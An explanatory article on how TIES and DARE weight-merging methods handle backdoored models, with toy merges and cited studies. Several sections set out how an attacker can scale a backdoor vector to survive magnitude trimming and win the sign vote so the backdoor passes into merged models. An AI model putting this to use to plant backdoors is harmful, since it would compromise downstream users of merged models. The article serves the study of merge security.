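# Backdoors in TIES and DARE model merges: what trimming, sign election and random dropping remove and what they keep

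## What do TIES and DARE do, and what does a backdoor look like in the weights?

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. It needs no further training and no training data. Two standard methods, TIES and DARE, discard part of what each model has learned, often most of it, before combining the rest. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam et al., 2023) introduced TIES, and *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE.

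A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker, such as a small image patch or an odd phrase. Merging a backdoored model with clean ones can carry the backdoor into the result. TIES and DARE both discard many weight changes, and whether they remove the backdoor depends on which changes each method discards and which ones carry the backdoor.

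### Fine-tuning, task vectors and task arithmetic

Most specialised models on public hubs are built from a base model that a company or laboratory trained on very large general datasets. Other developers fine-tune the base model by training it further on a narrower dataset, such as medical questions or Python programs, and publish the resulting weights. Fine-tuning keeps the architecture and usually changes the weights only slightly. In the fine-tuned language models that Yu and colleagues measured, most weights changed by no more than 0.002.

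Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave this change a name. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the base model:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

It has one entry for every weight in the network. Task arithmetic merges n models by adding their task vectors together, multiplying the sum by a number λ, and adding the result to the base:

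θ(merged) = θ(base) + λ (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The merging coefficient is λ. With a single task vector and λ = 1, the formula gives the fine-tuned model. With several task vectors, people normally choose a λ below 1, ideally by testing on held-out data. Yadav and colleagues used 0.4 for task arithmetic when they had no such data. Setting λ = 1/n gives the plain average of the n models. A small λ scales down every contribution, including a backdoor's, which is called dilution.

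Ilharco and colleagues tested adding task vectors on eight image-classification tasks, including satellite photographs and traffic signs. Merges of two models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. A vector of weight changes can therefore carry a behavioural trait as well as a skill, so it makes sense to treat a backdoor as a vector too.

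TIES and DARE require models fine-tuned from a shared base. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) lists identical architecture and identical initialisation as requirements for this family of methods. Models fine-tuned from one base share part of their training history, and the points on a straight line between them in weight space tend to be working models. Networks trained from different random starts generally lack this property, and simply averaging their weights does not work well.

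### Why people merge models from strangers

The main attraction of merging is its low cost. Without it, a team that needs five skills can store and serve five fine-tuned models, or gather all five datasets and pay to train one model on them at once. Merging requires only the weights of the fine-tuned models. MergeKit, the open-source library that Goddard and colleagues describe, loads only the parts of each model that the current step requires, so it runs on a laptop without a graphics processor. The user writes a short configuration file that names the models, the method (TIES and DARE are both available) and its settings. The developers report that people have used the library to create thousands of merged models.

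Merging can give good enough results to justify its use. In one test, Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the general chat version of Llama 2, which shares its base. Simple interpolation produced a model that scored 39.1 on US medical licensing questions, compared with 38.4 for Meditron, and 48.4 on a broad knowledge test, compared with 33.1 for Meditron. TIES did somewhat worse than interpolation here, and DARE combined with TIES did worse still. Using only ordinary processors, Yu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-parameter models into one that ranked first in its size class on a public leaderboard in January 2024.

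Most of the models in a merge come from strangers. To improve their own text classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face's model hub for compatible models, found 427, and tried adding each one's task vector. The best additions raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. The Hugging Face discussion thread *What is the density for TIES when using DARE* includes a typical recipe, which merges three models from three different accounts on top of the base model Mistral-7B. The names of two of the three suggest that they are already merges, so the final model probably draws on training data from more than three people. None of them has to disclose that data, and a downloader typically has only the weights, a description and some benchmark scores to go on.

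### TIES: trim, elect a sign, average what agrees

Yadav and colleagues started from a problem with task arithmetic that they call interference. If one task requires a large change to a weight that barely changed in the other models, and those small changes were useless, averaging shrinks the large change. If two tasks require changes to the same weight in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel and both tasks suffer. These sign conflicts already occur in merges of two models and become more frequent as more models are added. In merges of ten models fine-tuned from BERT, an older language model, close to 80% of weights were in conflict when the researchers kept nearly all of each task vector.

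TIES stands for "Trim, Elect Sign & Merge". It works as follows.

1. **Trim.** In each task vector separately, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute value and set the others to zero. The fraction kept is the density.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the trimmed entries t₁, …, tₙ of the n models and take the sign of the sum: s = sgn(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ).
3. **Take the disjoint mean.** For each weight, average only those entries whose sign is s. Entries of the opposite sign drop out, and so do zeros, which do not count in the divisor.
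4. **Scale and add.** Multiply the vector of averages by the merging coefficient λ and add it to the base weights.

Trimming compares an entry only with other entries in the same task vector, so a model with small changes throughout keeps as many of them as a model with large ones. The sign election chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude, regardless of how many models have that sign. Suppose four trimmed task vectors have the entries 0.6, −0.2, −0.3 and 0 at the same weight. More entries are negative than positive, but the sum is +0.1, so the elected sign is positive. TIES then keeps only the 0.6 and divides by the number of entries kept, so the disjoint mean is 0.6, whereas a plain average would be 0.025.

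That example also shows why λ is larger for TIES than for task arithmetic. The disjoint mean already divides by the number of contributing models, so 1 is a natural value for TIES, while task arithmetic needs something nearer 1/n. For people without validation data, Yadav and colleagues recommend a density of 20% and λ = 1. They chose these values by searching densities of 10, 20 and 30% and λ from 0.8 to 3.0 on eleven text tasks; λ values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 did equally well. With validation data, the best λ was often higher, such as 1.7 in a merge of seven models built on the language model T5-large.

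Across the eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest fifth of their changes performed about as well on average as the untrimmed ones, which supports using so low a density. TIES also produced better merges on eight image tasks with the larger of two vision models, reaching 86.0% accuracy compared with 84.5% for tuned task arithmetic. On the smaller T5-base, however, the fixed TIES recipe scored about 70%, while untuned task arithmetic scored above 73%. People who merge chat models often keep much more than a fifth of the changes. Yu and colleagues, for example, tried densities of 50, 70 and 90% when they ran TIES on 13-billion-parameter language models.

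### DARE: drop at random, rescale the rest

DARE, short for "Drop And REscale", pays no attention to the size of an entry. For every entry of a task vector, the procedure makes a random draw. With probability p, the drop rate, the entry becomes zero; otherwise it stays and DARE divides it by 1 − p:

τ′ = 0 with probability p, and τ′ = τ / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p

At p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 becomes either 0 or 0.01. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the entry's expected value unchanged, since p · 0 + (1 − p) · τ/(1 − p) = τ. Most of a language model's weights are in layers that multiply an input by a matrix, where each output is a sum of many inputs multiplied by weights. The expected value of each output therefore stays the same too, and with enough terms the random errors should largely cancel out.

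Yu and colleagues checked the argument by comparing a model's internal representations before and after dropping. With 90% of the changes dropped and the rest rescaled, the cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) stayed above 0.95 in every layer. Without rescaling, it fell to about 0.68 in WizardMath-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics. They also tried magnitude pruning, which is essentially the trimming step of TIES. Random dropping preserved performance better in most cases, especially at high drop rates. Rescaling after magnitude pruning at a drop rate of 0.7 lowered the score of 7-billion-parameter models on a set of school mathematics problems from 46.7 to 0.4. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest changes, and enlarging those distorts the model.

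DARE has no single recommended drop rate. The paper's main claim is that 90% or even 99% of the changes can be removed, but 99% worked for the 70-billion-parameter WizardMath and failed for its 7- and 13-billion versions, and a 70-billion-parameter instruction-following model already deteriorated at 90%. For merges of smaller text classifiers, Yu and colleagues searched for the best rate between 0.1 and 0.9. Their two published 7-billion merges used much lower rates, 0.3 and 0.5. DARE also requires the changes to be small to begin with. WizardCoder-Python-13B was built from Code Llama, which is a heavily retrained Llama 2. When Yu and colleagues computed its task vector against plain Llama 2, many entries exceeded 0.01, and dropping only 10% of the vector's entries reduced the share of a set of programming problems that the model solved from 63% to zero.

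DARE prepares each task vector, and another method, usually task arithmetic or TIES, then merges the results. Merging software tends to have a density setting for both TIES and DARE, as in Hugging Face's *Model merging* documentation. For DARE, the density is 1 − p.

DARE and TIES can be combined in two ways. In the version that Yu and colleagues describe, all of TIES, including trimming, runs after DARE. If DARE has zeroed at least as many entries as TIES would trim, trimming removes only zeros; if DARE has zeroed fewer, trimming also removes the smallest surviving entries. In the PEFT library, as described in Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, only the last two steps of TIES, the sign election and the disjoint mean, follow DARE. Random dropping replaces trimming, so no step ranks a model's entries by size. Users are not always sure which version they are running. In *What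 is the density for TIES when using DARE*, a reader of a recipe that set a density of 0.53 for all three models asked what density the TIES stage would apply. The respondent said it was presumably the same but had not checked.

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to stop tasks from interfering with each other in a merge, and Yu and colleagues designed DARE to remove redundant weight changes for the same purpose. Neither method was proposed as a security measure, so any filtering of backdoors would be a side effect. Both groups evaluated their methods on ordinary benchmarks, and neither tested a backdoored model. The impact statement on DARE warns that merged models may still produce harmful material, such as gender bias and racial discrimination.

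### What a backdoor looks like

An attacker installs a backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning data or altering the training procedure. The backdoored model answers correctly on clean inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a trigger. For language models, the trigger is typically a word or phrase. For image classifiers, *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a pattern and a mask that fixes the pattern's position. The pattern replaces the pixels inside the mask and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The patch can be as small as 1% of the pixels in some experiments. In one of the paper's examples, a merged model mistakes a 120 km/h speed-limit sign for a stop sign when the trigger is in view.

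The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Researchers also report accuracy on clean inputs, because people would notice a backdoor that damaged the model's normal performance and would not download the model.

To locate the backdoor in the weights, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, extended the idea of task arithmetic. The backdoor vector is the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task:

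β = θ(backdoored) − θ(clean)

Subtracting the base from both models shows what the attacker actually hands over:

τ(attacker) = τ(clean) + β

TIES and DARE operate on this sum and don't have access to its two parts separately. Whether trimming keeps an entry that matters to the backdoor therefore depends on how large the sum is at that weight compared with its size at the other weights.

When Pawlak and colleagues added the backdoor vector to a clean model in growing amounts, the ASR rose steeply while accuracy on clean images held up. By their sparsity index, an ordinary backdoor is spread across the network about as thinly as a legitimate task, rather than concentrated in a few abnormal weights, though an attacker can work to change that. The index is near 0 when all entries have similar size and near 1 when a few entries account for nearly all of the total. On CIFAR100, a standard set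 of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary task vector scored 0.327. The backdoor vector of BadNets, a classic attack with a fixed patch, scored 0.330, and that of the attack in *BadMerging* scored 0.333.

Two clean training runs on the same data end at different weights. The task vectors from such runs that Pawlak and colleagues compared on CIFAR100 had a cosine similarity of only 0.56. The backdoor vector β will therefore tend to contain ordinary differences between two runs as well as whatever produces the hidden behaviour, and those differences may account for part of the spread.

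### What the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues set out the threat model that most of the work on backdoored merges follows, and Pawlak and colleagues adopted it. The attacker supplies one model that performs well on its advertised task, either by uploading it to a public platform or by contributing it to a joint project. All other models in the merge come from benign providers. The attacker has the base model and a dataset for one task, but does not know which other models, merging method, coefficient, density or drop rate the person merging will choose. That person does not know whether any of the models has a backdoor. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the attacker prepares both models of a two-model merge. Each is safe alone, but the merged model is unsafe even without a trigger. This attack works only if the victim picks exactly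 those two models.

### A merge small enough to follow by hand

The following three task vectors belong to imaginary models with five weights each.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacker) | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B (benign) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| C (benign) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

Model A's backdoor is entirely in the fifth weight, so its backdoor vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.9). A's changes to the other four weights serve its advertised task. Models B and C are not part of the attack, but their training happened to lower the fifth weight by 0.3 and 0.4 respectively. The entries are hundreds of times larger than real weight changes, but this doesn't affect what the filters keep, which depends only on relative size, sign and chance. The main simplification is putting the whole backdoor on one weight,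 since ordinary backdoors are spread thinly across many. The backdoor survives at full strength if the fifth entry of the merged vector is 0.9, and is gone if that entry is zero or below.

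## Does magnitude trimming remove backdoor weights?

Trimming removes a backdoor weight when the change to that weight is small compared with the other changes in the same model. The absolute size of the change does not matter, and neither do the other models in the merge.

### Only the ranking within one model counts

Multiplying a whole task vector by a positive constant doesn't change how its entries rank by magnitude, so the same entries survive trimming. An attacker therefore can't get a weak backdoor past trimming by scaling up the whole vector, and scaling down a suspicious model's vector first doesn't help trimming remove a backdoor.

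If an attacker multiplies only the backdoor vector β by a factor c, trimming ranks the entries of τ(clean) + cβ. As c grows, the backdoor's entries come to rank above those of the advertised task. Purpose-built attacks such as *Merge Hijacking* (2025) combine this kind of scaling with magnitude-based sparsification of the backdoor vector.

Because the ranking involves no other model, an attacker can work out before release exactly which entries will survive at 10%, 20% or 50% density. The attacker only has to guess which density the person merging will choose.

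Implementations differ in which entries they rank together. Yadav and colleagues rank all entries of a task vector together. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a trim that works layer by layer, and *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging methods on a single encoder model, trims each weight tensor separately. With either of these narrower rankings, larger changes in other layers cannot displace a backdoor in a layer that fine-tuning barely changed. But if a backdoor is confined to a single matrix, trimming each tensor separately at 20% density keeps at most a fifth of that matrix's entries, while a ranking across the whole model might keep them all.

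### Measuring how much of the backdoor gets through

Counting the surviving entries is not enough, because some weights influence the triggered output much more than others. Let gᵢ be the sensitivity of that output to weight i, meaning how much the score of the attacker's chosen answer rises per unit of increase in the weight when the trigger is present. To a first approximation, the backdoor vector β raises the score by the sum of gᵢβᵢ over all weights. If K is the set of entries that trimming keeps, the surviving share is

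S = Σ(i in K) gᵢβᵢ / Σ(all i) gᵢβᵢ

A value of 1 means the trim left the backdoor's effect intact, and 0 means it removed the effect entirely. Values can fall outside this range when some entries of β work against the backdoor.

S differs from the attack success rate because a classifier switches to the attacker's class once that class has the highest score. Half of the original push might therefore be enough for nearly every triggered input or for almost none. The formula also treats each weight's effect as independent, which becomes less accurate as the trim removes more weights.

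In the five-weight merge introduced above, a density of 40% keeps two entries per model. A variant of the attacker's model, A′ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), has its backdoor spread evenly over the last three weights, which again add up to 0.9. If the triggered output is equally sensitive to those three weights, the backdoors in A and A′ have the same first-order effect before the merge. After trimming, the vectors are as follows.

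| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacker) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A′ (attacker, spread out) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (benign) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (benign) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |

Trimming keeps the whole backdoor in model A (S = 1) and removes all of it from A′ (S = 0). Multiplying A′ by ten gives (5, 4, 3, 3, 3), and trimming still keeps the first two entries. Doubling only the backdoor part of A′ gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). Two of the three backdoor entries then survive, and their sum is 1.2, more than the original backdoor.

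Trimming also changed the benign models at the fifth weight. It removed B's entry of −0.3, which would have worked against the backdoor, because the entry was too small relative to B's other changes. Trimming can therefore remove benign changes that oppose a backdoor as well as the backdoor itself.

### Ordinary backdoors are as spread out as ordinary learning

Real backdoors fall somewhere between A and A′. The sparsity index that Pawlak and colleagues used is Hoyer sparsity. For a vector x with d entries it is

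H(x) = (√d − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. Their values of about 0.33 on CIFAR100, for task vectors and backdoor vectors alike, were not peculiar to that dataset. On ImageNet100 and TinyImageNet100, two other collections of photographs, the task vectors scored 0.319 and 0.323, and the backdoor vectors between 0.324 and 0.327.

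For comparison, the index is 0.20 for a long vector of normally distributed entries and 0.29 for one with entries from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. In a Laplace vector, the largest fifth of the entries accounts for 52% of the total absolute size and 78% of the sum of squares. Task vectors are slightly sparser than a Laplace vector by this index, which helps explain why Yadav and colleagues could discard four fifths of the entries with little loss.

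However, the index does not measure overlap. Shuffling a vector's entries leaves its Hoyer sparsity unchanged, so a backdoor vector and a task vector that both score 0.33 may have their largest entries at the same weights or at entirely different ones. If the weights that matter to the backdoor were unrelated to the magnitude ranking, trimming to the largest 20% of entries would keep about 20% of the backdoor's effect.

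The true share is probably higher, because trimming ranks weights by their total change, including the backdoor's part, so weights with large backdoor changes tend to rank higher. For a rough estimate, suppose that the clean and backdoor changes are independent and normally distributed, and that the triggered output's sensitivity to each weight is proportional to the backdoor change in that weight. At 20% density, S is then 0.20 + 0.45r, where r is the backdoor's share of the task vector's sum of squares. A backdoor that contributes a tenth of that sum keeps about 24% of its effect, and one that contributes half keeps about 42%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real weight changes have heavier tails and are unlikely to fit the other assumptions exactly.

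A backdoor vector also contains ordinary differences between training runs, which may be large. At the cosine similarity of 0.56 between clean runs, the difference between two equally long task vectors is about 93% as long as either one. The part of the backdoor vector that produces the hidden behaviour could therefore be more concentrated than the index of 0.33 suggests.

### Where researchers have found the weights that matter

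Older work on image classifiers gives some reason to expect backdoors among large weights. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) examined networks with six kinds of backdoor and measured how much removing each filter (a small group of weights) reduced normal accuracy and weakened the backdoor. Most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters that mattered equally to normal accuracy. Some more advanced attacks produced backdoor filters with smaller weights, and these filters were hard to distinguish from redundant ones. However, these measurements concern complete weights, and a large weight may have changed little in fine-tuning.

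An experiment in *Evil from Within* (2023) comes closer to trimming. The researchers put a backdoor into a traffic-sign classifier, then applied the weight changes to the clean model one at a time, from largest to smallest. When training included a penalty to keep the number of changed weights as low as possible, 12 changes were enough for a success rate above 90%. An earlier method without that penalty required more than 1,000, still a tiny part of the network. But training altered only the final layer, and the model was not learning a new task at the same time, so the backdoor's changes did not have to outrank changes from another task.

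In language models, whether trimming removes a backdoor appears to depend on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested the hypothesis that backdoors occupy fewer weights than general ability by pruning six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Removing half of the attention heads cut the ASR of a backdoor that suppresses refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. This result fits the hypothesis, but the results for a backdoor that makes the model write negatively do not. Pruning half of the model's components lowered that backdoor's ASR from 46% to 26% and hurt general knowledge to a comparable degree. At 90% pruning the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, although by then the models were guessing on the knowledge test, and some of the "negative" text may have been the output of a broken model. Pruning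 is harsher than trimming because it sets weights to zero, whereas trimming returns them to their base values.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, did reset weights to their base values. Khilar's method looks for words on which a model's early-layer weight changes act unusually strongly. In 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top-ranked word fragment belonged to the trigger. Yet resetting all the weights that the method reads left the ASR at 0.97, so the backdoor did not depend on those weights. Other tests suggested that the backdoor was redundant across layers, since no block of four layers was necessary for it, though the first eight layers together were. With this kind of redundancy, S can understate survival, because the remaining entries may be enough to produce the backdoor behavior on their own.

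Research on backdoor removal has found that hidden and normal behaviour separate well in weight space. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero et al., 2025) estimated a backdoor's direction by fine-tuning an already backdoored image model on more triggered examples. Subtracting that direction reduced the ASR from above 90% to below 2% in all nine combinations of dataset and attack, and the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy. However, separate directions can use the same weights. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but all their entries have the same magnitude. A defender can subtract one vector without changing the other, but can't distinguish them by ranking their entries by magnitude.

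### Low-rank updates

Many people fine-tune language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices for each weight matrix it adapts. Multiplying the two gives the weight change, which generally has a nonzero entry for every weight in the matrix, so trimming can rank those entries as usual.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on five statistics of LoRA updates. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly in each of three model families. Overall size was the weakest clue, scoring between 0.57 and 0.61 when used alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of the entries are, scored between 0.79 and 0.98. Poisoning thus changed the shape of the update more reliably than its size, and trimming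 responds to shape. But the score counts a difference in either direction, so it doesn't establish that poisoned updates had more very large entries.

The poisoned adapters also had more concentrated singular values, which means that a few directions accounted for more of the update. This doesn't imply that the update was concentrated in a few weights. For example, if every entry of two vectors u and v is 1 or −1, the matrix uvᵀ has only one nonzero singular value, the most concentrated case possible, yet all of its entries have the same absolute size. A low-rank backdoor can therefore be easy for this kind of detector to find even when its weights have no differences in magnitude for trimming to select on.

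Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that poisoning a 1.5-billion-parameter model enlarged its gate projections the most. These are one of three kinds of matrix in the model's feed-forward blocks. Lelle then replaced internal signals during triggered runs to see which parts caused the behaviour. Doing this at the down projections, another of the three kinds, reduced the response to the trigger from 0.733 to 0.033, while doing it at the gate projections reduced it to 0.100. So the gate projections mattered, but they were not the most important matrices, even though they grew the most. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the random starting point of training affected the size of the updates more than the number of poisoned examples did.

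A backdoor can be easier to detect in a larger model. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) scores full fine-tunes of two Gemma models based on their weight changes. In the 270-million-parameter model, the top scores of backdoored and clean updates overlapped almost completely. In the 1-billion-parameter model, every backdoored update scored above 15 and every clean one scored below 12.5.

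The share of poisoned data matters too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tested models whose fine-tuning data contained 20% to 50% backdoor examples. It warns that if a large, legitimate dataset contained only a small share of poisoned examples, the main directions of the update would mostly reflect the legitimate data, and the backdoor could fall below them. The same should hold when entries are ranked by magnitude. None of these studies measured how much of a backdoor's effect comes from the largest fifth of entries in a complete task vector, which would settle whether trimming removes it.

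### A fifth of a large model is a lot of room

At 20% density, trimming keeps 1.6 billion entries in a model with 8 billion weights. An entry can be kept without being an outlier, because the cut-off for the largest fifth is about 1.6 times the average absolute value in both a normal and a Laplace distribution.

The advertised task also doesn't need every entry that trimming keeps. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) hypothesizes that, when people merge unrelated models, the large entries that TIES keeps are often just weights that vary a lot and don't reflect a coherent shared skill.

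A backdoor weakened by trimming may regain some of its effect later in the merge. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, TIES merges of four specialist models at 20% density kept on average 36% of the specialists' gains with a merging coefficient of 0.5, and 76% with a coefficient of 1.5. Raising the coefficient to recover useful skills also multiplies what remains of a backdoor after trimming by the same factor.

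## When does the sign vote delete a backdoor weight, and when does it protect one?

The sign election is the first step of TIES that compares the models. It removes an attacker's entry that loses the vote and keeps one that wins, which TIES then averages with the other entries of the same sign. If there are no others, averaging leaves the attacker's entry unchanged.

### One large entry against several small ones

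In the toy merge, trimming at 40% density leaves two entries at the fifth weight, A's backdoor entry of 0.9 and the benign model C's entry of −0.4. Their sum is +0.5, so TIES elects the positive sign and discards C's entry. The disjoint mean then divides by the number of entries left, which is one, so the merged vector receives the full 0.9. A plain average of the three untrimmed entries would have nearly erased the backdoor, leaving (0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4)/3 = 0.067.

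Most of the difference comes from the divisor. Trimming B's −0.3 raises the average from 0.067 to 0.167, and discarding C's −0.4 raises it to 0.3. Dividing by one instead of three adds the remaining 0.6.

A headcount of the untrimmed signs would have elected minus, because two of the three models lower this weight. The merged entry would then have been −0.35, the mean of B's and C's entries. Headcount voting is therefore a candidate defence, but it needs benign entries to count, and after trimming, the headcount at the fifth weight is a tie.

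The magnitude vote can also delete the backdoor. If C's entry were −1.0, the sum would be −0.1, TIES would elect minus, and the merged entry would be −1.0, with nothing left of A's change. The result flips at −0.9, so an opposing entry of −0.89 leaves A's 0.9 untouched and one of −0.91 removes it. If C's entry were between −0.6 and −0.9, TIES would elect plus only because trimming had already removed B's −0.3.

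An entry with the same sign as the backdoor weight can weaken the backdoor more than an entry with the opposite sign. If C's entry were +0.4 instead of −0.4, the disjoint mean would be 0.65 instead of 0.9.

The protection that Yadav and colleagues designed for a skill only one model has learned therefore also covers a backdoor only one model has learned.

### The odds when benign models disagree

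The attacker doesn't know the other models, so the outcome of the sign vote at any one weight is partly luck. The odds below come from reasoning about the algorithm under simple assumptions, not from measurements of real merges.

Suppose that five benign models each have an entry of +1 or −1 at some weight, independently and with equal probability, and that the attacker's entry is +4. The attacker's sign loses only if all five benign entries are −1, because their sum of −5 then outweighs the +4. This happens with probability 1/32.

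The attacker's odds are much worse if the five benign models' entries always have the same sign, either all +1 or all −1.

| Size of the attacker's entry | Chance of winning, benign signs independent | Chance of winning, benign signs identical |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Between 1 and 3 | 81% | 50% |
| Between 3 and 5 | 97% | 50% |
| Above 5 | 100% | 100% |

An attacker's entry that wins the sign vote still shrinks when benign entries agree with it. If the signs are independent, a winning entry of 4 produces a merged entry between 1.5, when all five benign entries agree with it, and 2.5, when only one does. The average over all 32 sign combinations, including the one where the attacker loses the vote, is 1.83, compared with 0.67 under plain averaging.

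Trimming further improves the attacker's odds by removing benign entries before the vote. At 20% density, if the models keep their entries independently, the chance that none of the five benign models has kept an entry at a given weight is 0.8⁵, or 33%. About a third of the attacker's kept entries are therefore at weights with no benign entry, and these pass through the disjoint mean unchanged, however small they are.

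Another 41% overlap with exactly one benign entry. If all surviving entries are about the same size and a coin flip decides near-ties, the attacker's sign wins at about 83% of the weights where its entry survived trimming. Without trimming, the same calculation gives 66%. So a backdoor can benefit from trimming even if its entries are no larger than those of the benign models, as long as they rank high enough within the attacker's own model.

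The independence assumption may overstate how many of the attacker's entries are unopposed. If fine-tuning tends to change the same layers most, whatever the task, benign models will keep entries at the attacker's weights more than 20% of the time.

### Merging different tasks or the same task

How often benign models vote for the same sign depends on the tasks they were fine-tuned on. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between the task vectors of image classifiers fine-tuned on different tasks, so these vectors are nearly at right angles. Pawlak and colleagues found similarities between 0.54 and 0.56 on three image datasets for models fine-tuned separately on the same task.

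If the entries are normally distributed, these numbers mean that two models for different tasks have the same sign at about 51% of weights, and two models for the same task at about 69%. The gap is much wider among the large entries that survive trimming. Where both models keep an entry at 20% density, the signs match about 56% of the time for different tasks and 99% of the time for the same task. Benign models for different tasks are therefore close to the independent column of the table above, and those for the same task are close to the identical column.

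Two task vectors can have their largest entries at the same weights and still have a cosine similarity of zero if their signs agree half the time. A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't show that the models change different weights, and it can't be used to count the unopposed entries.

When all the merged models are trained for the same task, the attacker's model has learned that task too, so many of its entries agree with the benign ones. If the backdoor pushes a weight in the opposite direction from the benign models, their combined magnitude usually outvotes it, and the merge drops the attacker's entry. The entry survives if it pushes in the same direction, but the disjoint mean then averages it with several benign entries. It can keep its full size only where the benign models have barely changed the weight.

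Similarity also lets an attacker estimate how the benign models will vote by training clean models on the same data. Pawlak and colleagues built a stronger attack partly by keeping only entries whose sign agreed across several backdoor vectors.

Pawlak and colleagues also compared same-task and different-task merges, but they used task arithmetic, which has no sign vote. Each merge combined one backdoored model with five clean ones, using a merging coefficient of 0.2. On CIFAR100, the attack from *BadMerging* had an ASR of 35% when the clean models were trained on the same task and 99.9% when they were trained on five other tasks. On ImageNet100 the difference was much smaller, 97% against 99.9%. The results fit the idea that models for the same task counteract a backdoor more, but they don't show what the sign election adds. This attack is also unusual in that the attacker first optimises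 the trigger to fool the base model, so the trigger can work to some extent even in a merge that contains no backdoored model.

### What different versions of TIES do with an unopposed entry

The size of an unopposed entry after the merge depends on the software. The instructions for the original code, *Resolving Interference When Merging Models* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), use the disjoint mean with merging coefficients from 0.8 to 2.5. The disjoint mean keeps an unopposed entry at full size, and a coefficient above 1 makes it larger than it was in the attacker's model. With a coefficient of 1.7, A's 0.9 becomes 1.53.

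Zhang and colleagues observed that ordinary backdoors work when the coefficient on the attacker's task vector is close to 1 and fade as it shrinks. With the disjoint mean and λ = 1, each unopposed entry in effect has a coefficient of 1, but contested and shared entries don't.

Zhang and colleagues describe TIES with a sum instead of a mean. They add the processed task vectors together and multiply the result by λ = 0.3. The *Ties Merging* documentation for FusionBench, a library of merging methods, also lists the sum as the default, with the mean and the maximum as alternatives, and reports the best results with a coefficient of about 0.3.

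A sum with this coefficient reduces A's unopposed 0.9 to 0.27, just as task arithmetic would if no other entry opposed it. The vote still removes C's opposing entry, though. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 and no trimming would give 0.06, because B and C would cancel most of A's change. The sum version of TIES therefore protects a backdoor from cancellation but not from being scaled down. In the sum version, benign entries with the same sign also add to the attacker's entry instead of diluting it.

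| Method | Merged entry at the fifth weight |
|---|---|
| Plain average, no trimming | 0.067 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.3 | 0.06 |
| TIES with disjoint sum, λ = 0.3 | 0.27 |
| TIES with disjoint mean, λ = 1 | 0.9 |
| TIES with disjoint mean, λ = 1.7 | 1.53 |

Many programs also let users set a multiplier for each model's entries, so it matters whether the program holds the sign vote before or after applying them. MindNLP's *merge_utils*, which has the same merging functions as Hugging Face's PEFT library, holds the vote first. It then applies the multipliers and divides by the number of agreeing entries, so an unopposed entry ends up as its original value times its model's multiplier.

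Suppose someone distrusts model A and gives it a multiplier of 0.1, while C keeps a multiplier of 1. MindNLP applies multipliers after the vote, so the vote still compares 0.9 with −0.4, elects plus and discards C's entry, and the merged entry is 0.09. If the multipliers were applied first, the vote would compare 0.09 with −0.4, and the merged entry would be −0.4. Under MindNLP's order, lowering a model's multiplier shrinks its own changes but doesn't reduce its effect on which other models' changes are discarded.

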